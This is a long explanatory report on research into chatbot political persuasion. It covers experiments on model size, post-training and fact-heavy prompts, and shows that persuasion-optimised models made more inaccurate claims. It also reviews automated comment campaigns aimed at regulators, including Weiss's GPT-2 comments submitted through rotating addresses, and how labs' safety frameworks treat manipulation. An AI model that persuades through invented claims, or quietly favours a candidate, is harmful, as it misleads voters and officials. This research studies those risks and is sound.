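*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that people can like a message without changing their attitude, so asking them how convincing they found it is not enough to measure persuasion. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, add that such ratings rarely correlate with attitude change.

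Some researchers compare a chatbot with a neutral activity, some with a human persuader, and some with a second chatbot that argues the opposite, so their figures are not directly comparable.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments ran in Britain from 4 December 2024 to 12 May 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They released the results in July 2025 and published them in *Science* later that year.

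A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about three points more. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive, although many people had feared that persuasiveness would keep growing with size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would move opinions by 1.6 points more. Post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a huge body of text, could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two were presumably the same size.

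The team also did its own post-training to make models more persuasive. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations made almost no difference. A second method used a reward model, a separate model that predicts how far each possible reply will shift the listener. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of two freely available Llama models by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller model's effect rose from about six points to nine, matching that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

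That result matters for misuse because a propagandist can run a small model on their own computer without OpenAI's permission or the safeguards in its products. On the commercial models, which were already more persuasive, the same method added only 0.6 points.

The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. Those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, the most of the eight strategies tested. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and exchanges personal experiences, also did worse.

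Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more of them were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The team did not directly control the number of claims, so something else about fact-heavy conversations may explain part of the pattern. But the link also appeared when they compared training methods.

### More claims, less accuracy

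The team checked the claims with a model that had web access and whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a subset. It rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as accurate. But the most persuasive models were less accurate when instructed to use facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under those instructions, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the figures were 56% and 70% in one study and 72% and 82% in another.

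Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. It would be 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across all the conditions they tested. Each conversation would contain about 22 claims, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the study had between five and six claims, and about one of them (16%) was inaccurate.

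The falsehoods may not make the chatbots more persuasive. In one condition, the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, however, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing evidence uses up the good evidence first and then starts making inaccurate claims.

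Later experiments suggest that listeners don't notice false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' feeling that their partner had "lied or made things up". Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

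These results make AI dangers harder to rank. The 2023 survey of AI researchers listed false information and the manipulation of public opinion separately, but the two overlap in these experiments, because a model that tries hard to persuade also spreads more falsehoods, even if nobody has asked it to lie. The models persuaded people by giving apparent reasons. When the claims are true, this is closer to rational persuasion than to manipulation, but someone who changes their mind because of an invented statistic has still been misled.

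The method also works for correcting false beliefs. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect persisted at a two-month follow-up. The conversation in which GPT-4 argued about steel girders is an example. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper in which Costello and others found that language models can effectively convince people to *believe* conspiracies. The outcome depends on the instructions written by whoever deploys the chatbot.

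### What personalisation adds

Much of the early alarm about AI persuasion, including the 2018 forecast by Brundage and colleagues, concerned personalisation. To test the effect of personalisation properly, researchers have to compare a tailored message with a good general one rather than with no message at all.

The best-known evidence for tailoring arguments to the individual comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 people for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person defended a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent also saw the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers measured whether people moved towards the opponent's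 side.

When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than with human opponents who had no such data. Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64% of the time, leaving out ties. Without the data, its odds were 22% higher than a human's, a difference that could easily be chance. Human opponents were no more persuasive with the data than without it.

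The original article concluded that personalised GPT-4 strongly outperformed plain GPT-4. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. They still estimate that tailoring raises the odds of persuasion by 49%, but the plausible range runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. Each version of the opponent had only 150 debates, too few to tell whether personal data gives a very large benefit or none.

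Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of personalisation much more precisely in the British experiments. They tried putting a participant's views into the prompt, training models on personalised conversations and using a reward model that took personal details into account. Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, an improvement of about 5%, and no single method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial issues in the United States.

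Earlier work had given more support to the idea that personalization makes AI-written messages more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported that participants rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when these matched their ideology, and were willing to donate more to politicians who used them. However, the study compared liberal messages with conservative ones, and a liberal who prefers the liberal message may like a good general message just as much. Some of the evidence also came from participants' own ratings of persuasiveness, which are a poor guide to whether a message changes minds.

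Another reason for the disagreement may be that every conversation is already somewhat personal. If a voter writes that she worries about her rent, the chatbot can talk about rent without having a profile of her. The experiments therefore estimate how much a profile adds to this. Age and party affiliation may add little, and Salvi and colleagues found that the style of GPT-4's arguments barely changed when it had this information. They had also told the model to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. With so little room for facts, choosing the right argument may matter more than in a long chat.

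A 5% gain from personalisation is still worth having if a campaign already has the data and the software writes each version for almost nothing. But the campaign would probably gain more from choosing the right audience. In the British experiments, the average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position, compared with 9.4 overall. Some of that gap arises because people who already agree have less room to move. Opponents may also be less willing to start the conversation.

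The experiments used a few personal details and, in most cases, a single conversation. They provide little evidence of how persuasive a chatbot would be if it had talked to someone every day for a year and remembered everything.

### Voters in three countries

Changing someone's view of a policy may be easier than changing their vote. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested how well chatbots persuade voters about candidates in real elections. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025) reports that the study included more than 5,800 people in the United States, Canada and Poland, plus 500 who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs.

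In the American experiment, in late summer 2024, over 2,300 participants each exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and had instructions to stay respectful and factual. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people who talked to a chatbot supporting the candidate they opposed moved towards that candidate, by an average of almost four points in one group and about 2.3 in the other. Weaker effects remained a month later. Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

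Lin and colleagues also asked whom people would vote for if the election were held that day. They report in their supplementary results that the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris model, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with the pro-Trump model. Talking to a chatbot that backed their candidate also raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by two to three points on a 100-point scale. There was little room for a larger change, because at least half of these supporters had already said they were certain to vote.

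The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Canadians who had talked to a model supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to choose him than those who had talked to a model supporting his rival, Pierre Poilievre. The corresponding difference for Poilievre was 9.8 points. In Poland, the differences were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and about six for Karol Nawrocki. These figures compare models supporting opposing candidates, so they overstate the effect of either model alone. Support for Carney rose five points from before to after a conversation with the pro-Carney model.

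Americans' views may have shifted less because most had held firm opinions of Trump for years. That would fit Simon and Altay's argument that voters in American general elections are particularly hard to persuade.

Lin and colleagues also varied the chatbots' instructions. When they told the pro-Poilievre chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, its before-and-after gain fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. The gain did not clearly drop for Carney, or for vote choice in Poland, so the evidence that facts make chatbots more persuasive is less consistent here than in the British experiments. In Poland, a chatbot without participants' personal details changed vote choice about as much as the tailored version. It raised turnout intentions less among Trzaskowski's supporters, but this was one of many comparisons and the difference may have been due to chance.

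Models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told the models to be truthful. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". Argyle considers such persuasive fabrications "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance". That claim goes well beyond the measurements. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, and the researchers did not observe how they voted.

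### Debate champions and paid canvassers

A chatbot that shifts opinions by ten points may be no more persuasive than a good canvasser, so Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally. They ran four experiments between 16 October 2025 and 13 May 2026 and analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

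The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The table shows each group's effect compared with a neutral chat.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
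|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In the first two experiments, no individual human was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI was on average. Among people who had initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

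The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This makes the result easier to explain and to limit. The AI did not need any special insight into human weakness, and its lead might shrink or vanish in a medium where people speak at the same pace as the AI. The rules of the experiment also held the humans back by barring them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer. A real canvassing firm could give its staff a library of good paragraphs, but it could also replace the staff with the AI.

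People give up little by changing an opinion, so the last experiment involved money. The researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and asked how much of it they would donate to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI can affect behaviour, though it is easy to give away part of a pound one has just received.

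In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who re-rated their political opinions, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human canvassers' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The AI's remaining effect on opinions is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, because it lasted for months.

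### People who can leave

Nearly all of these results come from people who had signed up for paid studies. In the British experiments of 2024 and 2025, participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, yet they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. However, they had set aside time for a study, whereas a campaign's chatbot might interrupt people who are doing something else. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how many people would keep up such demanding political discussions outside a survey.

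Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with a political chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. When they later offered $1 for taking part, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. In the transcripts, paid survey participants also appeared more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through Meta.

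The experiments therefore can't show how an unpaid person would react. People who would never start such a conversation are missing from the samples, and they may be harder to persuade. Outside an experiment, someone who gets annoyed can close the window before the chatbot has presented all its facts. They can also ask a friend, watch the other side's advertisement or forget the conversation. If they would otherwise have read a misleading leaflet, the chatbot may leave them better informed.

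### What a political advertisement costs by comparison

Chen and colleagues also ran two experiments, with about 5,200 people in each. In the first, in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state tuition at state colleges. Support rose by about 13 percentage points, and about five points of that remained after five weeks. A three-minute video of a teacher did just as well. In the second, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

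This appears to contradict the results with debaters and canvassers. The prompt is one likely reason. Chen and colleagues told the chatbot to build rapport, show compassion and use simple language, in line with earlier research on canvassing, and the British experiments suggest that this approach persuades less than presenting many facts. Video may also be good at persuading people who have to watch it.

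They calculated from these results that recruiting people to talk to a chatbot cost $74 per persuaded voter with unpaid Meta users, $53 with the $1 reward and $48 through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Traditional advertising cost $100 per persuaded voter.

The comparison is much less favourable to chatbots than it looks. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would remain outside the experiment. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, while assuming that the chatbot's full effect would remain. With the median answer, the advertisement would shift 0.7% of viewers instead of 0.05%, and the cost would fall from $100 to about $7. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the chatbot. They also count each person who came to support a tuition policy as a "vote", though many of these people would presumably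 vote for the same candidate as before.

### From an experimental effect to votes

A rough calculation for a hypothetical election with four million voters shows which assumptions matter most. In the first scenario, a campaign advertises its own chatbot a month before the vote. In the second, a chatbot that people already use for information quietly favours one candidate.

| Step | Campaign's own chatbot | Chatbot already in wide use |
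|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | 50%, or 2,000,000 | 20%, or 800,000 |
| Keep talking | 0.9%, or 18,000 | 50%, or 400,000 |
| Change their vote | 2%, or 360 | 2%, or 8,000 |
| Still changed on election day | 40%, or 144 | 40%, or 3,200 |
| Left after opposing campaigns | 50%, or 72 | 100%, or 3,200 |

The 0.9% comes from the Meta advertisement with the $1 reward, the 2% is close to the change in vote choice among Americans, and the 40% is roughly what remained after a month in the British experiments. The 20% matches the share of American voters who planned to use AI to research a race in 2026. The other percentages are guesses. The first column is based on the assumption that the rival campaign wins back half of the voters, and the second on the assumption that nobody notices the bias in time to respond.

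The campaign's own chatbot gains 72 votes. At the prices Chen and colleagues paid, the conversations would cost about $66,000, or $900 per vote. If all of those voters had switched from the rival, the margin between the candidates would change by 144 votes, in an election where half a percentage point is 20,000 votes.

The second scenario changes the margin by up to 6,400 votes, or 0.16 percentage points, which could decide only a very close race. But if vote choice changed by 5%, as in the Canadian experiment with the pro-Carney model, and the conversations took place too close to election day for the effect to fade, the margin could move by 40,000 votes, or one percentage point. The change would be far smaller if people who ask a chatbot for a polling station's opening hours never go on to discuss the candidates.

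The main obstacle for an outside campaign is therefore getting people to talk to a chatbot, and a company whose chatbot they already use has largely overcome it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could give power to the companies that build and control it, because they decide what their models will argue for. Researchers who test these chatbots would probably notice a large bias, but they might miss a subtle one for a while.

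All of this assumes one conversation per voter. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day might hear its arguments again before the effect of the first conversation has faded, or might get bored and stop listening. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research.

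## Automated advocacy aimed at legislators and regulators, 2017 to 2026

Legislators and public agencies invite letters and pay staff to read or at least count them, whereas a campaign that uses a chatbot to change how people vote must first get voters to talk to it. Campaigns aimed at officials also need to influence far fewer people. In June 2025, an air-quality board in Southern California voted 7–5 to reject rules that would have phased down gas heaters. The agency had received more than 20,000 emails against the rules through a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy.

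### Why letters work on officials

Officials read mail partly to find out what the public thinks. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner explain that politicians have long treated letters as a sign that people care about an issue, because letters take effort to write. A legislator who receives 300 letters against a tax may still like the tax but vote against it because she now thinks she would lose support by backing it. If software wrote the letters, she has learned very little about the voters or the tax.

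Weiss explains in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* that a US federal agency proposing a rule must consider every relevant comment and justify its decision in light of them, but that no comment obliges it to act. In principle, a thousand copies of one argument count no more than a single copy. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, calls the alarm about fake comments "over-wrought" and blames a misconception of what this process is for. That argument is good for a federal agency with a large legal staff, but weaker for a local board of politicians who must also win elections.

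An automated campaign has five steps:

1. The organisers choose a decision, ideally one that few people follow. The Southern California agency usually gets fewer than ten comments on an item.
2. They identify the officials and what might move them. In a sponsored interview, Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California Scored an Unexpected*, the consultant Matt Klink credits the software company with noticing that board members held elected county seats, and with turning talk of pollutants into talk of family budgets.
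3. Software writes many distinct messages, so that they don't look like copies of a form letter.
4. The organisers attach names and addresses, preferably those of real constituents.
5. They submit the messages by email or through the agency's website, sometimes from many internet addresses and at irregular intervals to hide the automation.

Language models have made the third step almost free. They help little with the fourth because, although they can invent residents, they can't obtain consent from real ones.

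### Net neutrality, 2017

The largest known case took place in 2017 and did not need modern AI. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that New York state investigators judged nearly 18 million of the comments fake.

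Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments opposing net neutrality, or about 50 cents each. The firms running the campaign copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that these people had agreed to join. One used data stolen in a breach. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, and investigators could not trace another 1.6 million.

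The software was simple. In one campaign that Weiss describes, it built sentences from interchangeable phrases, such as "I strongly" and "I'd like to". Eight slots with three options each give 6,561 versions of a sentence. Analysts could spot the pattern afterwards. Kreps and Kriner report that only 6% of all the comments were unique.

The FCC repealed the rules by three votes to two. The fake comments probably did not change the outcome. Internal documents show that the industry campaign wanted to give the chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, which suggests that he had already made up his mind.

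### Weiss's test on a Medicaid proposal, 2019

In October 2019 Max Weiss tested whether machine-written comments would be harder to spot. Idaho had asked the federal government for permission to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss took 18,896 comments on similar proposals from 17 states, replaced the local names with Idaho ones and used the text to train the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The model produced 179,034 different comments. He read about 2,000, kept the 1,001 most coherent and had a program submit them from an old laptop over four days.

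Weiss's automated comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 the government received. The website seemed to block his laptop after 897 submissions, but the program continued through internet addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. Weiss then asked 108 people, all of whom had passed a test with easier examples, to tell his comments from the others. They were right 49.63% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. He told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have changed the decision.

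Weiss helped the model by discarding about half of the output he read, and the judges were online workers rather than officials who handle such comments every day. But the texts contained invented evidence as well as opinions. One was written as if by a social worker with 35 years' experience, and another as if by a parent with diabetes. This is a problem for the argument that the number of comments doesn't matter in rulemaking, since an agency that weighed only their content would still be weighing invented evidence. Courts had already blocked similar Medicaid changes in three states over a failure to consider comments showing that the changes undermined the programme's purpose.

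### Letters to 7,200 legislators, 2020

In 2020, Kreps and Kriner had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, then had GPT-3 write similar ones. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, some written by students and some by the model, and compared how often the offices replied to each kind. They assumed that a busy office would not answer a message that was obviously written by a machine.

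Legislators answered 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the machine-written ones, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. The results differed by issue:

| Issue | Replies to machine-written letters compared with human ones |
|---|---|
| Gun control, health | Virtually the same |
| Education | Slightly more, but possibly by chance |
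| Policing, reproductive rights, taxes | Fewer, by up to about 4 percentage points |

Gothamist's headline slightly overstates the result. A gap of 1.9 points means about 11% fewer replies and is unlikely to be chance in a sample this large, so some offices noticed something. One legislator became suspicious of a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

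A reply is also only a modest success, since an office can answer a letter politely and never think about it again. Kreps and Kriner did not measure votes or positions. Their experiment shows that one machine-written letter can pass as a constituent's, but it doesn't show what a thousand such letters would achieve.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

By June 2026, plans for energy projects and environmental rules were attracting large numbers of comments, often produced with automation and AI, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Several disputes followed a similar pattern, but the use of AI to write the messages is unproven in all four of these:

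| Decision | Who ran the campaign | Consent of the people named | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas heater rules, Southern California, 2025 | CiviClick, hired by Matt Klink; his client is unknown | Of five people who answered the agency, two had sent a message and three knew nothing of it | Board rejected the rules |
| Gas pipeline, North Carolina, 2025 | CiviClick | Constituents told two county commissioners that they had not written | Effect unknown |
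| Air-quality rules, San Francisco Bay Area, 2025–26 | Speak4, paid by the Bay Area Council, a business group | Ten people denied sending the emails | Staff recommended a one-year delay |
| Data centre permit, New Mexico, 2026 | Not established | Residents and several officials denied writing or approving comments | Undecided in mid-October 2026 |

The Southern California case is the best documented. The Los Angeles Times article *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reports that more than 20,000 messages came through CiviClick, a Washington company. Klink, who hired CiviClick, is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the region's gas utility. Klink did not answer questions about who paid for the emails, and the lobbying connection does not show that the utility did.

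It is doubtful that AI wrote the letters opposing the clean air initiative, the most famous case of suspected AI comments. Wilkins's *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* describes CiviClick's advertised message generator, which varies the wording automatically. But the company's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the Los Angeles Times after the article was published that AI had not written these letters, and Planning Magazine reported in June 2026 that the agency had not definitively concluded that it had.

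The evidence on consent is thin too. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, reports that the agency contacted 172 of the people named and heard back from five. Even if those five were a random sample, three denials among them would be compatible with a true share of forgeries between about 15% and 95%. Clevinger suggested that people had forgotten, which is possible after most of a year but does not explain an email thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his staff had drafted. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) treats the whole batch as fake, which nobody has established.

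The emails may have changed the result. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and a single switched vote would have produced a tie. Klink said in a sponsored interview that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", but a consultant has an incentive to claim that. The board might well have voted the same way without the emails, since almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and one board member who voted no cited the cost to households. The agency expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths over several decades.

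*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the software company sent at least 85 letters in the Bay Area. This is a small number, but it may be enough to matter where few residents write. Green also reports that the oil company Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The donation is poor evidence that Chevron paid for the disputed emails, because newspapers had already reported them in March, but the council was still campaigning against the rules when it received the money.

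*New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise* (Bowling, 2026) describes the state attorney general's review of 17,419 comments on an air permit for a data centre intended for Oracle and OpenAI. The review raised suspicions about comments on both sides. About 60% of all comments were the same supportive form letter, sent from some 9,000 internet addresses. Another 4,700, mostly opposed, came from 17 addresses. One computer sent 22 comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations. The attorney general did not say who was responsible, and identical letters can be sent without a language model.

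These cases give some support to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), which argued about six weeks after ChatGPT's release that the chatbot was unlikely to cause new problems in federal rulemaking. The proven abuse is using people's names without permission, which was already the main abuse in 2017. AI could still make matters worse by making such letters harder to find. Investigators in New Mexico found the form letters easily, but would have had more trouble with ten thousand different ones.

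### Helping people write, and inventing people who agree

AI can also bring in people officials seldom hear from. A tenant who speaks little English may know more about the mould in her building than anyone at the housing department, yet be unable to write a formal comment. Companies can pay someone to write one. Kreps and Kriner (2023) accept in *How AI Threatens Democracy* that a chatbot's help with a letter to an official could strengthen civic engagement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection makes the same point about public comments in its legislative analysis *SB 1159* (2026). It is unclear how many of the people who write today would otherwise have stayed silent.

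The important difference is whether the person named as the sender knows what the message says and agrees with it. An AI-written letter expresses a tenant's view if she reads and approves it, whereas a letter that a consultant types by hand and sends in her name without asking is a forgery. Some cases are less clear, such as someone who ticked a box on a website a year ago and is still counted as a supporter.

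Even if every sender was real and willing, the number of letters would mean little. Clevinger said his company had contacted more than half a million people from its own database to get the 20,000 messages. The senders would be 4% of a selected list, and about one in 850 of the 17 million people who live in the district.

California legislators have proposed two remedies. SB 1159, which the state Senate passed 38–0, would stop AI systems from counting as members of the public under laws on participation and transparency (KALW, *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions*, 2026). AB 1736 would bar organisations that employ lobbyists from faking public support or using a person's name without permission (California Assembly Committee on Elections, *AB 1736*, 2026). AB 1736 fits the known cases better because it covers forged letters whether or not AI wrote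 them.

Filtering out AI text would be a mistake. Kreps and Kriner mention detectors that are close to 90% accurate. If such a detector wrongly flagged 10% of human writing, it would reject 1,000 of every 10,000 human-written letters. It would also block the tenant while letting the consultant through. Checking identities makes more sense, although every extra step will deter some real residents. The Southern California agency is considering a secure portal.

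If officials stop trusting their mail, honest letter writers also lose influence. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings. Those are good substitutes on issues such as gun control, but local problems such as a dangerous junction are rarely the subject of polls. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) set out to study how political attitudes and behaviour change once people know that AI may have written letters to officials.

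### Missing from the expert rankings

None of the expert rankings described so far lists automated advocacy as a separate harm. The closest of the eleven scenarios in the 2023 survey of AI researchers is the manipulation of large-scale trends in public opinion, but forged letters can leave public opinion unchanged and deceive only the officials trying to gauge it. On the list used by Saeri and colleagues, a respondent could reasonably classify the letters as either disinformation or targeted manipulation. Experts would also find the harm hard to rate as a single item, because its severity depends on the decision at stake, which might be a parking scheme or a rule that prevents 2,500 deaths.

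## 2025: laboratories and regulators disagree about manipulation

AI companies also rank dangers in their safety rules. They prioritize some by setting capability thresholds, testing new models against them and committing to a response, and leave the rest to ordinary policy. In 2025, leading companies differed on whether to give manipulation this priority. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers in April. In July, an EU code of practice listed harmful manipulation alongside loss of control, and in September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list.

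### OpenAI removes persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI graded each risk from low to critical. Its recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion when the company dropped the category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

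The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025 and deals only with severe harm. By this OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a capability if the risk meets five criteria:

- plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm
- measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm
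- severe: the harm could reach the level defined above
- net new: nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible remedy.

OpenAI decided that biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. If a model reaches the "high" level in one of these areas, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches the "critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must stop developing the model until it has specified those safeguards.

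OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criteria they fail. One is probably severity. If a chatbot swung an election, it might kill nobody and cause no financial loss that anyone could calculate, so it would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Persuasion may also fail on measurability. Researchers can measure how far a conversation moves an opinion, but they can mostly only guess how a ten-point shift would lead to thousands of deaths.

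The gas heater rules in Southern California are a borderline case. The agency expected them to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths, so the case might pass the test of severity. No one has proven that AI wrote the letters against the rules. Even if it did, the case might fail two other tests, because the deaths would be spread over decades and a lobbying firm could have organised similar letters in 2021.

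OpenAI also has a second list of capabilities that don't yet meet the criteria but need more research. Persuasion is not on that list either. The list does include nuclear and radiological threats, although OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains what replaced the persuasion threshold. The company relies on its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), on restricting the use of its tools in political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigating misuse, including influence operations. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and supports labels that show where content came from.

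These measures mostly address what users do after a model's release, whereas a threshold requires the company to test the model before release and perhaps hold it back. They also do little once somebody runs a freely available model on their own computer. Some critics objected when the change was announced. Shyam Krishna, a research leader in AI policy, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI "appears to be shifting its approach".

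A more cynical possibility is that OpenAI wanted to avoid product delays. Under the old rules, it could not release a model that still scored above medium after safeguards, so a rise of one level in the persuasion score might have delayed a release. No public evidence shows that this was the motive, and OpenAI stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk altogether in the same revision.

### Google DeepMind adds a threshold

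Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 22 September 2025, sets a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this would reasonably result in additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Before releasing such a model to the public, the company must review a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. It can continue to develop the model before that review.

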